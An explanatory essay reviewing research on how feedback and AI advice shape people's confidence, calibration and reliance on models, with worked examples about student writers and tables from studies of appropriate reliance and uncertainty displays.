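Milička and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but it is better discrimination. We can't judge calibration here because we can't tell whether a rating of 4.2 out of 7 is too high for someone who is right 65% of the time. Many studies of feedback record only average confidence, which would not have shown the main benefit.

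People without feedback seem to have relied on mistaken rules. For example, they tended to judge stiff, formal texts to be AI-written. Someone who follows this rule will feel sure whenever one text is much stiffer than the other, and will be wrong whenever a person wrote the stiffer one. A few people without feedback were wrong on most of the pairs, which is unlikely if they were only guessing.

Dunning describes a similar mistake about money. When researchers asked what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people answered £200 instead of £265 because they thought it would grow by the same £5 each year. These people were quite confident in their answers, while people without a firm theory were more aware that they didn't know.

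Confident mistakes like these are a good target for feedback because a clear verdict contradicts the rule. Writers have mistaken rules too, such as the belief that longer words always make an essay better. But a writer can't tell from a score of 60 which of her rules is wrong. She might learn this from a rubric with a low level for vocabulary and a note that some of her words are out of place, or from a good prose comment that makes the same point.

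Feedback on essays is also much less clear than feedback on the text pairs. Each pair had a right answer, and people were told 17 times whether they had answered the same kind of question correctly. A writer may get only a few scores in an hour, each score combines many decisions, and competent markers can disagree. Right-or-wrong feedback may therefore bring confidence closer to skill more easily than an essay score would.

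None of these three studies compares plain-text feedback with structured feedback. The counselors and the programming students received structured feedback, but the researchers compared it with practice alone or with nothing. The people who judged Czech texts received only a verdict on each answer. The studies suggest that feedback can make self-judgments more informative, but they give no evidence that dividing feedback into criteria works better than a clear comment with the same content.

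An experiment that gave writers the same evaluation as either a paragraph or a table could also test whether feedback makes confidence match skill better, if the writers predicted their marks for unaided revisions. The better format would lower predictions that were too high and raise those that were too low, in both cases by more than in a group that received no feedback.

### Whether people can learn to judge themselves

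Ordinary experience with feedback does not seem to be enough to make confidence match skill. Ehrlinger and colleagues studied students taking course exams and members of college debate teams, who already had practice and had received feedback. The poorest performers still overestimated how well they had done. In other studies, the researchers offered rewards for accuracy, which did not solve the problem either. This suggests that the poor performers could not see their mistakes, rather than that they did not want to admit them.

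Showing people their own performance helps some of them judge it more accurately. Dunning describes a class of 95 medical students who were learning to resuscitate patients. Thirty-six students failed the test, and only three of them realized they had failed before they watched a video of themselves. After the video, 17 of the 36 realized it, but more than half still did not.

Perhaps some of them did not know what correct technique looked like, so watching the video again would not help. A writer who rereads a disorganized essay has the same difficulty. A description of good organization would give her something to compare the essay with, which is the best argument for expecting structured feedback to improve self-judgment.

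Kruger and Dunning trained students in logical reasoning to address this lack of knowledge. They report that improving the students' skills helped them recognize the limits of their ability. Learning can therefore make people more modest, which might explain why the plain-text group lost confidence while its revising improved. But the group with the interactive rubric learned more and became more confident.

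Louie and colleagues cite recent reviews which found that efforts to make self-assessment more accurate had a limited effect on learning or performance. They recommend measuring skills objectively and helping the weakest people improve, while keeping up their morale. More accurate self-assessment can still be useful, because a student who knows she organizes essays poorly can ask someone to check the structure before she hands one in, even if she cannot yet fix it herself.

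Writers could practice judging their own skill by predicting their feedback before they see it. Suppose the student who wrote about school starting at ten expects level 3 for organization and level 2 for vocabulary, but receives 2 and 3. Her predictions are right on average, but she has misjudged both criteria. She can read why the sentence about buses interrupted her argument, then check whether she predicts her organization level more accurately next time. With plain-text feedback, she could predict only the overall score unless the comment covered each criterion.

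None of these studies tested such an exercise. Its effect might disappear once the rubric is gone, or writers might learn to predict the model's feedback instead of the quality of their work. Researchers could check by asking writers, some weeks later and without the rubric, to predict the marks that human teachers will give to a new essay.

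## How self-confidence affects reliance on a model's answers

A writer who has become less confident in her ability to revise may accept more of a model's suggestions, including bad ones. Bai and colleagues did not measure this, since they did not give the writers wrong advice afterwards to see whether they would follow it. The evidence on how confidence affects reliance comes from other tasks, mostly ones with right answers, such as logic problems and guesses about strangers' incomes.

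### How people choose between their own answer and the model's

Suppose a student is 85% sure that a sentence she wrote is grammatical, and a model suggests a correction. She thinks the model is right about grammar 80% of the time, so she keeps her sentence. Later, after a discouraging comment, she is only 70% sure of a similar sentence, so she accepts the model's correction to it. Neither her grammar nor the model's has changed. If her sentence was fine and the correction was wrong, she has added a mistake to her essay.

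*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Chong and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept an AI system's answer when they were less confident in their own.

Low confidence is useful if people feel it mainly about their mistakes. Ben, the invented test-taker with good discrimination, was 90% sure of each of his six right answers and 65% sure of each of his four wrong ones. Suppose he can consult a model that he knows is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. He keeps the six answers he is 90% sure of and takes the model's answers to the other four, about 3.2 of which will be right. He ends up with about 9.2 right answers out of ten, more than he or the model would get alone.

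Now suppose discouraging feedback lowers all his ratings by 15 points. He is 75% sure of his right answers and 50% sure of his wrong ones, so he takes the model's answer every time and gets 8 out of 10. He is better calibrated than before, because his average confidence has dropped from 80% to 65%, much closer to his actual accuracy of 60%. He can still tell his right answers from his wrong ones, but he makes worse use of the model.

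### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model's answer when it is right and keeping one's own when the model is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to answer a question, showing them the model's answer, and letting them change their minds. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who agrees with the model was persuaded by it or already agreed.

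Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set aside the questions on which the person and the model agree from the start. They define two measures for the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's own errors that they correct by following right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's own right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

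Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always made the right choice would score 1 on each. They are widely used, but the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats them as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether the approaches are valid across different kinds of task.

Researchers need both measures because one can improve at the other's expense. Suppose a person initially gets 20 questions wrong that the model gets right, and 20 right that the model gets wrong. If she switches to the model's answer half the time, she fixes 10 errors and loses 10 right answers. If lower self-confidence makes her switch 80% of the time, she fixes 6 more errors but loses 6 more right answers, so she gains nothing overall. With a better model, there might be 40 errors to fix and only 10 right answers to lose. The same increase in switching would then fix 12 more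 errors and lose only 3 more right answers.

| How often she switches | 20 errors to fix, 20 right answers at risk | 40 errors to fix, 10 right answers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 fixed, 10 lost | 20 fixed, 5 lost |
| 80% of the time | 16 fixed, 16 lost | 32 fixed, 8 lost |
| 80% when the model is right, 30% when it is wrong | 16 fixed, 6 lost | 32 fixed, 3 lost |

In the last row, she gets better at telling good advice from bad. This helps with either model, while a general increase in switching helps only with the better one.

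A discouraged writer with a very good model might therefore hand in better essays, because she accepts more of its suggestions. Her lost confidence would hurt her work when the model was wrong or when she had to write without it.

### Explanations can make all advice more persuasive

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone gave their own answer before seeing a model's. For half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model's answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right about only half of them.

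People who saw the highlighting corrected 38.9% of their errors, compared with 29.6% for those who saw only the verdict. When the advice was wrong, they kept 69.5% of their right answers, compared with 71.9% for the verdict-only group, a difference that could be due to chance.

People seem to have mostly ignored the model, whether it was right or wrong. They switched from a right answer to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to right advice at almost the same rate, 29.6%. This is a simpler explanation for the 71.9% of right answers they kept than the one Schemmer and colleagues give, that people could recognize wrong advice. With the highlighting, the two switching rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, so the explanations may have helped people a little in telling good advice from bad, but a change of that size could also be chance.

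In other studies, explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow advice, whether good or bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no sign that they increased reliance on right advice more than reliance on wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, trusting all of it more is enough to raise appropriate reliance overall.

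*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off. People who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own errors than people whose explanations only listed the important features of the case. But when the advice was wrong, they kept fewer of their right answers than people who got no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain and could be close to zero.

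Longer explanations may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people who get long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking the facts or logic. A rubric with a reason for every grade is a long explanation, so if the model wrongly marks down a writer's vocabulary, a fluent reason might convince her to replace words that were right.

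### People who misjudge their own ability

We would expect overconfident people to be too reluctant to take good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this on 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions with a model's help. The model was right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, people estimated how many of their final answers were right.

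| Estimate of own score | Switched after disagreeing with the model | Own errors corrected | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 27% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 67% |

As expected, people who overestimated their scores switched less often and corrected fewer errors. But they also kept the smallest share of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which doesn't fit the idea that overconfidence just makes people stick to their own answers. These shares are rough, because each person saw wrong advice on only two of the six questions.

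The way He and colleagues formed the groups may explain some of the pattern, because rejecting good advice can itself make a person look overconfident. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right, and both disagree with the model on two questions where it is correct. The one who accepts its advice scores four and counts as accurate, while the one who rejects it scores two and counts as overestimating herself.

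Half of the participants then took a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four more questions and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves seemed to use the model's advice somewhat better after the tutorial, although the improvement did not pass the researchers' strict test for significance. People who had underestimated themselves used the advice much worse, correcting 45% of their errors instead of 68% and keeping 30% of their right answers instead of 72%.

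He and colleagues suggest that participants who had underestimated their own performance may have felt superior to the model after learning how well they had done. If so, raising the confidence of people who doubt themselves could be harmful even when the added confidence is justified.

Regression to the mean is at least as likely an explanation. Underestimators who had been lucky in the first round would tend to do worse in the next with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between those who had the tutorial and those who did not. They think the good and bad effects cancelled out. Comparing underestimators who had the tutorial with those who did not would be a better test.

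Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, set out to improve people's confidence in individual answers. Their participants read short profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one study, 241 people worked without AI, and most of them used one of three methods meant to improve their calibration:

- Some had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong.
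- Some could bet on each answer.
- Some first made 20 practice guesses, learned the correct answers, and saw a chart that compared their confidence with their accuracy.

Giving reasons and practicing with feedback both improved calibration compared with using no method, but betting did not. People who used no method had the worst calibration, yet they were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups that improved.

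Ma and colleagues then gave 117 people advice from a model that stated its confidence. About half of them had first practiced with feedback. When they disagreed with the model, the people who had practiced were more likely than the others to choose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the model's. They also gave fewer wrong final answers when the model was right, but not when it was wrong.

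This is weaker evidence for better reliance than it seems. Practice had also improved people's first guesses, which were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Under the measure that improved, someone whose first guess was right still counts as having used the model's advice well, even though they didn't need it. On profiles where people and the model disagreed at first, the trained group's final answers were not significantly more accurate. The training may have helped mainly by improving the first guesses.

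People who follow the more confident side also depend on the model's confidence being a good guide. The researchers based their sets of 20 profiles on a pattern in which the model had low confidence on ten and got six of them right, and had high confidence on the other ten and got nine right. The model was well calibrated on average, but its confidence was misleading on the six profiles it got right with low confidence and the one it got wrong with high confidence. On misleading cases like these, the trained people made more errors than the untrained ones.

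### When a model's confidence changes people's own

How confident a model appears can also change people's own confidence. Li and colleagues had 270 people make the same kind of income guesses in three rounds of 40 guesses each. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, after each guess, they saw a model's guess and its stated confidence, which averaged 80%.

People's average confidence moved closer to the model's in the second round. When they worked alone again, it was still closer than at the start. Their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. In the second round, three quarters of them were overconfident but still less confident than the model, so moving toward its confidence level made their calibration worse. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, but this relationship had almost vanished by the third.

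The drift was weaker among people who learned after each guess whether they had been right. Li and colleagues suggest that these people could judge themselves by their own results. No group did all three rounds without the model, so some of the change may have come from repeated guessing.

In the version where people could change their answers after seeing the model's, those with worse calibration rejected correct advice more often but also accepted wrong advice less often. Since most of them were overconfident, this fits the idea that higher self-confidence makes people switch less, whether the advice is right or wrong.

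If people copy a model's level of confidence, a cautious model might make overconfident people more realistic. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices who judged the likelihood that images of white blood cells showed a type that can be a sign of cancer. They practiced with the correct answers, then saw a model's prediction after each judgment, and finally worked alone.

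The model was right about 94% of the time. One group of people saw cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore often close to 0 or 100%. A third saw only the model's verdicts.

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration when they later worked alone, cutting their calibration error by about a third. People who had used it gave fewer extreme probabilities but were no better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart. They seem to have lowered their confidence in general instead of learning which cells were hard to judge.

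Ben's example shows why a general fall in confidence may not improve reliance, even if it improves calibration. The experiment did not test whether the novices would use advice better.

These results do not apply directly to the writers who got plain-text feedback, because their scores came with no indication of the model's uncertainty. Giving a likely range, such as 55 to 65, might keep writers from treating a score of 60 as exact. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the fall in their confidence.

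Showing a model's uncertainty can have unexpected effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as one number for the whole answer, a number for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

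| Uncertainty shown for | Confidence in own final answer, out of 5 | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.25 | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 4.09 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 3.96 | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 4.16 | 73.0% | 64.8% |

People who saw uncertainty for the whole answer or for each step were less confident in their own final answers, but they did not agree with the model more often. They rated their confidence only after seeing the model's answer, and their final answer was often the same as the model's, so they may have been less confident because they doubted the model. This result does not necessarily contradict the idea that less confident people rely more on AI.

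The word-by-word display raised agreement by about 6 percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. This closely resembles the invented case with 20 errors to fix and 20 right answers at risk.

People who saw the step-by-step display also searched the web less and clicked on fewer of the links they could have used to check the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But people who saw the display were no more accurate than people who saw no uncertainty, so the display may have made them feel that the answer had already been checked. A rubric that divides an essay's grade into parts might have the same effect, although this experiment did not involve feedback on anyone's work.

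### What follows for the design of feedback

A model could ask writers to estimate their own mark before it shows them a score. The best support for this comes from research on having people answer before they see advice. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. The effect of also asking for a confidence rating is much less certain, because everyone in the main experiments on self-confidence and advice gave a rating first.

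The largest trial of such ratings in teaching has the same gap. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice-exam system for a biology course with 1,002 students. For every question, students had to rate their confidence and explain their answer. They later received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for each question: whether they were right, links to the textbook, comments from a language model, or both links and comments.

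The kind of feedback made no significant difference to exam performance, with average scores between 72.6% and 74.5%. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the system's main benefit to the ratings and explanations. In interviews, some students said that writing down their reasoning showed them when they were only guessing. They also read the feedback most carefully when they had been sure of an answer that turned out to be wrong. Others typed filler or kept choosing the middle of the confidence scale.

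The evidence for these benefits comes from students' own reports, because no group practiced without the ratings. About a quarter of the students answered a survey, and 82% of those respondents reported feeling more confident in the exam about topics they had practiced. The researchers did not test whether that confidence was justified, or whether students became better at rejecting wrong advice.

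The burden would be smaller for essays, since a writer would need to predict only one mark per draft, or one level for each criterion. Nobody has tested this, but making the prediction would plausibly lead her to notice when it differs from the model's assessment, and to reread her essay before deciding which is right.

The group that used the interactive rubric improved most at revising alone, which is some evidence that showing criteria and reasons helps teach writers to revise. There is no similar evidence that it helps them reject bad suggestions, and research on explanations suggests it might make those suggestions more convincing.

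How much people rely on a model may depend on the kind of reason they are given. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who based their decisions on the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI system, while people who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and skeptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. But it suggests that feedback should point to something the writer can check herself. For example, she can reread her essay to see whether the sentence about buses interrupts the argument about sleep, but if the feedback is only that the organization is weak, she has to trust the model's judgment.

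Scores should also rise when a revision improves the essay. This is an inference from complaints about scores that barely moved and from Li and colleagues' finding that people who learn their own results are less influenced by a model's confidence. No experiment has varied how much scores change after a revision and then measured reliance.

A responsive score could encourage writers to rely too much on the model. If the same model suggests changes and grades the result, the score may go up whenever the writer accepts a suggestion, and she will learn to accept them all. A separate model or a human marker could grade the writing instead, so that accepting a bad suggestion might lower the score.

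Finally, designers should test people without the tool. Researchers have tested skill this way, including in the essay experiment, and found that good assisted work does not guarantee learning. But these tests can't measure how well people handle wrong advice, because they include no advice.

To measure that, researchers could give writers either plain-text or structured feedback, then a new draft with both good and bad suggestions. For the paragraph about school starting at ten, a good suggestion might be to move the sentence about buses, and a bad one to change "tired students learn less" to "tired students learns less". Before seeing each suggestion, writers would decide whether to change the sentence and rate how sure they were.

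If plain-text feedback lowers writers' confidence in general, they should accept more suggestions, both good and bad, than writers who received no feedback. If it makes them doubt mainly the sentences that need work, they should accept more of the good suggestions and still reject the bad ones.
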